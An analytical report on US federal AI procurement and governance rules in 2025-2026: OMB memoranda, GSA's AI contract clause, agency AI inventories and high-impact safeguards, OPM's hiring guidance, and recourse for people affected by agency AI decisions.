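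M-26-04's demands are modest. Agencies should avoid asking for model weights and do not have to test a model's political neutrality themselves. They should describe the requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", which makes it easier to terminate a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Where practicable, they should amend existing contracts before renewing them.

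M-26-04 covers LLMs inside other software and, unlike M-25-22, has no exclusion for common commercial products. It does exempt national security systems, incidental use by contractors, and models under free open-source licences. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Her first objection is more serious, because an agency may receive a vendor's own account of its training and its own bias scores without ever running a test that could contradict them. Agencies can at least fix old contracts when they come up for renewal.

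OMB also now highlights a different type of bias. Under M-24-18, vendors of rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI had to supply results of tests for discrimination where appropriate. M-26-04 gives a pair of prompts on a political topic as its example of a bias test. Such a test can show that a chatbot is politically slanted, but not that a benefits model makes more mistakes about disabled applicants.

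### A standard clause from GSA

M-25-22 leaves each agency to write its own contract terms, but GSA began drafting standard ones in 2026. The first draft, published on 6 March, would have overridden a vendor's own terms of sale, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). The draft would also have given the government a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose". Together, these two terms would have prevented a vendor from using its own terms to forbid a lawful use.

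Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* linked the draft's timing to the government's break with Anthropic, which had sought contract limits on the Pentagon's use of its model Claude. OMB's memoranda don't cover that national security dispute, but civilian vendors could see from it why the licence mattered.

GSA asked for comments on a narrower second draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted that the new draft drops the sweeping licence, protects trade secrets and caps the vendor's decommissioning costs. Alston & Bird, another law firm, wrote that GSA meant the draft for its government-wide contracts.

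Industry remained unhappy with the draft. The Professional Services Council (PSC), a trade group for government contractors, welcomed the protection of vendors' intellectual property. But PSC (2026) said it would be unworkable to pass duties down to developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer may not know that a contractor has built its model into a government product. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the draft, including its use of the "unbiased AI principles". Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the draft.

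GSA issued the final clause in late September 2026 as a class deviation, a departure from its purchasing regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes several concessions. Duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had requested. The clause drops most references to the unbiased AI principles and instead requires vendors to make "reasonable efforts" to build LLMs that prioritize accuracy and objectivity. It also caps vendors' liability for decommissioning costs after termination for cause at 25% of the order's value, although EO 14319 makes vendors pay those costs without mentioning a cap.

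The clause covers chatbots, AI agents and document tools in which an LLM is a material feature, if they handle government data. Vendors have seven days to report changes that materially increase bias, weaken safety guardrails or degrade performance. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, adds that vendors have 72 hours to report material violations of the clause, and that it still overrides conflicting commercial terms. The clause restores part of what M-25-22 removed, but not M-24-18's broader reporting of serious incidents, which can harm people even when the vendor has not broken the contract.

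The government may also run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend use of a model at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that she supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the clause a significant improvement but thought officials could still use it to pressure a vendor. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah" and said the changes reflected how unworkable the principles were. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, saw many improvements but feared some terms would still keep companies out of the government market.

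McSherry's concern is well founded, because the clause gives vendors no standard for predicting what an official will consider ideological. GSA's retreat may also have left the clause too weak to meet EO 14319, which still requires contracts to mandate compliance with both principles. The clause mainly lets the government request documents and testing methods relating to them, so an agency that buys through GSA may need to add its own terms to satisfy the order.

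The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Formal rulemaking was still to come in late November, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post that recommends parts of the clause to private buyers. GSA can rescind the deviation before that rulemaking, but vendors that have already signed contracts containing the clause would generally remain bound by it until the parties changed the contract or it ended.

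## What agencies did with the new rules, from 2025 to late 2026

M-25-21 required agencies to publish compliance plans, yearly inventories of their AI uses, and summaries of any determinations and waivers. These documents are the best evidence of which safeguards agencies applied, but they are self-reported, and many agencies published them late or left parts blank.

### Compliance plans in autumn 2025

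The plans were due on 30 September 2025, the day before a 43-day government shutdown began. *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), an article on the federal technology news site FedScoop, counted roughly 20 plans. For nine of the two dozen or so major agencies, it found neither a plan nor the AI strategy that M-25-21 also required.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which handles border control, immigration enforcement and airport security, had one of the more detailed plans. It had written its own risk management framework, as promised a year earlier. Before granting a waiver, its chief AI officer would consult the senior AI official in the relevant branch of the department and write an assessment of the system's risks in the setting where it would be used. DHS would then record the waived practice in its inventory and review the waiver every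 year. It did not disclose whether it had granted any waivers.

The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency (CSOSA), which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., had much less in place. Langevin found that the agency was still writing its policy on granting and tracking waivers and that its AI governance body was still working out its procedures. CSOSA reported no specific barriers to using AI, though it mentioned general pressure on funding and staff. It expected to need no waivers.

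The contrast supports Langevin's warning about uneven protection, but good procedures did not guarantee results. DHS had the staff and the framework but still published its safeguards almost four months late.

No agency said in its plan that it had approved a waiver. Four, including CSOSA and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), said they had found no use that needed one.

### The 2025 inventories

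Agencies had a poor record of publishing AI inventories. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required by the main federal AI directives. Nearly half of agencies had published no inventory, although they were demonstrably using machine learning. In December 2023, GAO found that only five of 20 agencies' inventories were comprehensive. The Small Business Administration published none from 2021 to 2024 and released its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026).

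The 2025 round was more complete. After the shutdown, OMB moved the publication deadline from 2 December to 28 January 2026 and released a combined file in April. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies, 69% more than in 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the total at 3,611 but the increase at 105%, because it used an early count of 1,757 for 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gave the fuller 2024 total as about 2,133.

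Some of the growth came from better reporting. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, and told FedScoop this was mainly because it had begun to list research projects (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

In 2025, agencies labelled 445 AI uses high-impact, compared with 351 labelled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. Their share of all reported uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, partly because NASA added new entries. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%. The VA had 215 of the high-impact uses, many of them medical.

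Brookings also tried to follow individual systems from one inventory to the next, which better tests whether the new definition mattered. Among the uses it could match by agency and name, 175 kept a risk label, 32 lost one, and eight gained one. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law enforcement tools, including one that helps FBI field offices prioritize threats. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. The new rules therefore removed safeguards from a minority of existing systems, though this comparison cannot show how agencies would have classified new ones under Biden's rules.

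Agencies also determined that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the principal-basis test was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision. Her test would be simpler to apply, but it could also cover a search tool that finds a file for a caseworker. Biden's definitions had also used the principal-basis test.

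The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shows how much depends on the label. It classed only two of its 447 uses as high-impact, and neither was fully in use. In 2024 it had reported four rights- or safety-impacting uses, and none of them kept a risk label, as FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* found:

- A Palantir system extracts details about separated migrant families from notices written by border officials. HHS decided that extracting facts was not a principal basis for any decision. This is plausible, though a mistake could hide the fact that information about a child's parents is missing.
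- Another tool was to help staff with a backlog of reports about the safety of children released from federal care. In 2024 HHS said it would recommend which reports to handle first. A similar entry in 2025 does not mention this, so HHS may have dropped the function or only the description.
- Two tools still in development would help to review applications to health-worker scholarship programmes. One would do a "first cut at scoring" of applicants' essays. HHS did not list either as even presumed high-impact, which is hard to explain for a tool that scores applicants for federal money.

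DHS used determinations more heavily. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active high-impact uses in DHS's January inventory and 46 that DHS had presumed high-impact but determined were not. One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that ELITE only produces standardised addresses. Officers go to those addresses to make arrests, although the legal grounds for an arrest come from elsewhere.

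DHS did label Mobile Fortify high-impact. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use the app to identify people from their faces and fingerprints. DHS deployed it in May 2025. By January 2026, ICE had not finished the app's impact assessment or monitoring protocols and had no fail-safe or appeal process for it. This did not yet break the rules, because M-25-21 gave agencies until April to comply.

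### How many uses had the safeguards

OMB required agencies to report on the minimum practices only for high-impact uses that were fully deployed. Even so, Brookings found that more than 85% of those entries lacked some of the required information. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's file, gives the answers for all 445 high-impact uses:

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
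|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Staff training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Feedback from users and the public | 47 | 81 | 0 | 317 |

Some of the blanks are for pilots and systems in development, for which agencies did not have to answer, so the blanks overstate how many required answers are missing. The file also seems to lack at least one large correction. In April, VA said it had filled in these fields for 90 deployed uses and complied with the rules, yet the file shows completed testing for only 45 uses across the government.

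Even with blank answers excluded, agencies reported a working appeal process for only 16 of 128 uses, or one in eight.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The answers and the updated inventories varied widely:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
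| Veterans Affairs | Reported compliance for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Reported compliance for its one high-impact use, which removes personal information; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Reported compliance for its one high-impact use, but listed monitoring and independent review as unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information on appeals for its two other high-impact uses |
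| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Relabelled two Microsoft Copilot uses as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, HHS, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update and did not answer |

Agencies withdrew some systems but rarely explained why. The State Department said it had decommissioned nothing, although its inventory listed a pilot as retired. Some relabelling may have been reasonable. For example, the Department of Energy may have been too cautious when it first labelled Copilot, a general office assistant, as high-impact.

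Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop identified one in use, at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory, where the CAIO had waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. But Energy labelled that tool not high-impact, which meant it needed no waiver. Agencies have little reason to seek waivers when determining that a tool is not high-impact removes all the minimum practices at once.

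When FedScoop published its report, DHS had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings said this was no excuse, because agencies had known about the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) added that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024.

Agencies had struggled under Biden's rules as well. OMB granted one-year extensions for 206 uses in 2024, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024). Agencies had by then reported only 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses (MeriTalk, 2024). The agencies that received extensions had asked for more time and given reasons, while several in 2026 published nothing.

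### Homeland Security's update in July

By the time DHS updated its inventory in late July, it had filled in most of the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) also found several changes that meant the rules no longer applied to some systems.

Customs and Border Protection downgraded a tool for checking travellers' identities on mobile devices, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had published. ICE reclassified its licence plate reader as a pilot, though DHS had listed it as operational since September 2025. ICE also removed the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in progress". M-25-21 sets no maximum size or length for exempt pilots, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether ICE was entitled to do this.

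By contrast, the Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and described its safeguards, though it marked an appeal process as not applicable. ICE retired two high-impact tools. One, the Hurricane Score, had rated immigrants from one to five since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. The other, in use only since January, scored job applicants' résumés. DHS did not say whether the minimum practices influenced either decision.

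ICE also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although in January it had listed the tool as still in development. Tom Bowman of CDT praised the detail in the new entry but pointed out that the public had learned about the tool a year late.

### What auditors found

GAO published two government-wide audits in spring 2026. One of them, *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026), compared OMB's guidance with ten privacy challenges that an expert panel had identified. The guidance fully addressed two of them, on staff skills and on expanding AI use with privacy protections in place. It did not specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider. GAO recommended that OMB fill the gaps by issuing new guidance or helping agencies share information. OMB did not comment.

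The second audit, GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026), covered AI purchasing. OMB wanted agencies to use an online repository to share what they learned from buying AI. FedScoop reported that officials at GSA, Defense, DHS and VA told the auditors they were not prepared to do so because their agencies' policies did not require them to collect lessons.

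These audits covered guidance and purchasing. Neither was designed to test whether particular high-impact systems met the minimum practices, so the compliance figures are still based on what agencies chose to report.

### The hiring memo of August 2026

On 27 August the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, gave agencies a way to use AI in hiring without the minimum practices. M-25-21 presumes that AI used for hiring decisions is high-impact, and a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it. But the memorandum also recognises that AI can contribute to such a decision without being a principal basis for it, and *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) relied on this distinction. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, consulted OMB on his reading.

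He argues that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. In his view, human oversight alone is not enough, because the review must supply "the decision's own justification". If officials merely approve what the AI produces, the use is high-impact.

Kupor applies this to common tasks. AI may summarise a résumé against the job's minimum requirements if the official also examines the underlying documents and would reach the same result from them. AI may recommend rejecting an applicant if the official checks the reasons against the application and records an independent conclusion. In OPM's view, even AI that scores and ranks candidates is typically not high-impact if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the candidate's answers, but it becomes high-impact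 if nobody can review how it reached the score.

An agency that relies on this reasoning must still document its determination for the CAIO. It must also check that the AI applies veterans' preference correctly and is accessible to disabled applicants. The agency must protect applicants' data, keep auditable records, and keep existing routes for reconsideration open.

OPM wanted to speed up federal hiring. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer, Starr, wrote that hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. He explained that agencies had been treating any AI in hiring as high-impact, partly because a personnel officer who tries something new takes the blame if it goes wrong, while others get the benefits.

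Anex-Ries of CDT welcomed the clear instructions but objected, in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome and still not be labelled high-impact. His "most striking example" was AI that assesses and summarises candidates. He also noted, as Kupor does, that the label does not prohibit anything and only requires sensible safeguards.

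Kupor's reading fits the words of M-25-21, and his conditions are strict, but they conflict with the purpose of the memo. An official who saves a lot of time is probably relying on the AI instead of reading every application as carefully as before. Kupor also lets agencies establish the accuracy of résumé screening through sampling, which makes it even harder to distinguish reviewing applications from relying on the AI. Anex-Ries's objection is to the principal-basis test itself, which OPM did not write and cannot change. But OPM could have recommended testing and monitoring for all applicant screening, which would help show whether officials' reviews were genuine.

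### What a person harmed by a federal AI decision can do

M-25-21 requires agencies to offer human review or an appeal, "when appropriate", to people who lose a benefit or a job because of a high-impact system. Those people cannot sue to enforce the requirement, and few agencies had reported a working process by April 2026. If an agency has determined that a system is not high-impact, the memorandum does not require review or an appeal.

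Agencies must post inventories of the AI systems they have disclosed on the "/ai" page of their websites, with an email address for enquiries. An entry can name the vendor, describe the system's output and link to a privacy assessment. It cannot show whether the agency used the system in a particular person's case.

Older laws apply whatever the label:

- **Privacy:** The Privacy Act of 1974 lets people see and correct personal information in many government systems, as GAO explains. This is useful if the AI worked from a wrong record. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, however, and agencies can exempt many law enforcement files. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires a privacy impact assessment before an agency buys or builds a system that handles identifiable information.
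- **Civil rights:** A rejected job applicant can file a discrimination complaint, but proving unintended discrimination has become harder. OPM (2026) removed from its hiring rules all references to the Uniform Guidelines, long-standing federal standards for checking whether a selection method screens out one group more than another. It acted after a Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026 called the guidelines unlawful. Congress wrote liability for unjustified disparate effects into employment law in 1991, and neither step repeals that statute.
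- **Administrative law:** Many benefit programmes have their own appeals. A court can also generally set aside a final agency decision that is arbitrary or that the agency has not adequately explained. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. That would be bad for agencies in court, and so might help the person challenging them.

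Getting evidence is likely to be the main obstacle. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record, but it may if the agency relies on the output in a decision. Even then, agencies can destroy some intermediate records once they have produced the next document, so an AI summary of a claimant's file may no longer exist when she asks for it.

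### Whether the duties still applied in December 2026

M-25-21 appears to still be in force in December 2026. Kupor treated it as controlling in late August, and no replacement is known to have been issued since.

Trump's June 2026 national security memorandum called for closer partnerships with AI companies and better protection of advanced models and data centres (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). It was aimed at national security agencies, and there is no sign that it changed agencies' duties when using AI for benefits, hiring or other civilian purposes.

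The effect of the September 2026 "super intelligence" order is less certain. If the order only directed OMB to revise the memorandum, agencies would have to follow the current version until OMB revised it, as they did with Biden's memoranda in early 2025.
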